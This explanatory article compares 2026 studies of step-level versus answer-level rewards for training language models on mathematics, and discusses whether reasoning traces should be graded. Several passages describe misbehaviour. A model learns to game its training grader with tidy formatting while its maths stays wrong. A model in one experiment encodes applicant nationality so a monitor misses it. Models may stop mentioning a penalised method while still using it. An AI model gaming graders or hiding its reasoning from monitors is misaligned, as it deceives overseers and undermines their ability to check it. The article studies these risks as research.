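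VeriGate's gain is modest. Agrawal and colleagues report average improvements of about 20% for the small model and 12% for the large one, but these are averages of relative changes, and the average scores rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. On one test of 30 problems, the larger model solved three instead of two, a relative improvement of 50%. Dr.GRPO, a different answer-only method, averaged 26.6% on the small model, so more than half of VeriGate's gain there was achievable without step scores.

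Agrawal and colleagues also show how a model can exploit a step grader. On a set of hard problems, the model trained on multiplied scores averaged 0.51 from the grader used in its training but only 0.03 from a different grader. VeriGate's model averaged 0.20 and 0.14 from the same two graders. Both models answered fewer than 2% of the problems correctly. The first model had learned to produce features that its training grader scored highly, such as a tidy numbered format, but its mathematics was still wrong.

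VeriGate credits earlier steps for later scores, which MONA does not allow. A version of VeriGate without this crediting did worse on five of the six tests and the same on the sixth, so at least in this small experiment, some of its accuracy depended on it.

### Why the studies disagree

Palandye and colleagues found a much larger benefit from step rewards, using an even smaller model with half a billion parameters. They trained it on GSM8K's school math problems in five ways, including three mixtures of process and outcome rewards. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions that ran much longer.

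| Reward | Right answers on 1,319 problems | Valid traces among 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | Not reported |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |

In Palandye and colleagues' study, process rewards alone gave ten points more than outcome rewards alone. In Agrawal and colleagues' study, replacing answer rewards with multiplied step scores cut the small model's accuracy on GSM8K from 71.1% to 31.2%. The results seem most likely to differ because the step rewards came from different sources. Palandye and colleagues compared numbers with a reference solution, while Agrawal and colleagues used a learned grader that the model could exploit. The last calculation in a GSM8K solution also normally gives the answer, so Palandye and colleagues' "process only"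 reward partly rewarded right answers.

Model size may also matter, but the studies differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect. Good step rewards helped the larger model less than the smaller one in experiments by Xie and colleagues and by Agrawal and colleagues. A larger model succeeds more often, so it learns more from answer rewards. The smaller model also suffered most from rewards it could exploit. The largest model in these studies has 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems.

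The studies also disagree about reasoning. Palandye and colleagues say in their abstract that process-only training produces more valid steps, but in their results it came last, with about 10 valid traces out of 45. A judge often found contradictions in the model's long solutions. The model could earn its reward by matching a number from the reference solution, which doesn't require a coherent argument, and still get the answer. Uesato and colleagues had found roughly the opposite, with process-based training giving better traces and similar answers. Adding a small outcome reward gave the most valid traces in the newer study, though 45 problems are too few to settle why.

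### Can answer rewards teach a model to check steps?

Fan and colleagues give an inequality that helps to explain why the grader they trained only on whole-solution verdicts also became good at finding wrong steps:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H(e) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is the information that the grader's written reasoning, Z, contains about the correctness of the steps, Y, beyond what the network had computed before writing, R. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the verdict, D, before the grader reasons. The second reflects the grader's remaining error rate, e, and the third is the uncertainty about D that would remain even if one knew which steps were correct.

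Suppose right and wrong solutions are equally likely before the grader reasons, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the grader then errs 10% of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits. If knowing the steps leaves 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the verdict, the reasoning must contain at least 0.33 bits about the steps. But if knowing the steps leaves 0.6 bits, the right side is negative and the inequality sets no useful minimum. The remaining uncertainty about the verdict is higher when bad steps lead to right answers, and in tasks where an agent fails because it never took a necessary action.

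The grader needs to write its reasoning for this to work. When Fan and colleagues had it give labels without written reasoning, training improved its score for finding errors by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when it wrote its reasoning. The result concerns graders, so it doesn't show that a model rewarded for right answers will also solve problems with better steps.

All the 2026 training comparisons rely mainly on mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Yang and colleagues note that many important tasks lack such a check, including creative writing and complex agent tasks, which can have several good results. Stuhlmüller and Byun's argument is about tasks like these, so a few points gained or lost on competition problems are little evidence for or against it.

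### The cost of rewarding the trace

When training rewards a model for traces that a grader scores highly, the model can learn to write better-looking traces without changing the behaviour the grader was meant to detect. A model that loses marks for writing "strike out the sixes" could switch to dividing, or it could keep striking out digits and stop mentioning it. Either change would raise its score, but after the second, the trace would no longer show the method the model used.

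OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders don't see the reasoning trace during reinforcement learning, so they can reward a model for its answers and actions but not directly for how its reasoning looks. The main argument for this is that the trace stays more useful as evidence. If a model plans to cheat, nothing in training directly teaches it to leave the plan out. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a monitor checked a model's notes on loan applications for mentions of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode the applicant's nationality in a form that the monitor missed, and used it in the decision.

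A grader that can't see the trace can't penalise a bad method that reaches the right answer. For a forecast that nobody can check for 30 years, hiding the trace would also deprive developers of the kind of feedback that Stuhlmüller and Byun consider most useful. Hiding the trace from graders doesn't guarantee that it is faithful either, because the same network writes the trace and the answer, and rewarding its answers can change how it writes the trace. If OpenAI hid traces from graders when training GPT-6 Astra, the model's traces were still less informative to monitors than its predecessor's.

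Developers could instead ask for a separate written solution, reward its steps, and leave the private reasoning unscored. Xie and colleagues came close to this by switching off the model's longer reasoning mode and scoring the solution it presented. This approach would work well for a proof or a report that people want to check on its own merits. But a high score would apply only to the presented solution, and the model could have found its answer another way.

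Developers who keep the trace out of training must still decide what to do when a monitor flags a problem in it. They might change the training problems or fix a flaw in the answer check. If they instead retrain the model until the monitor flags nothing, they will again be selecting for traces that look good, even though no grader scored the traces during training.
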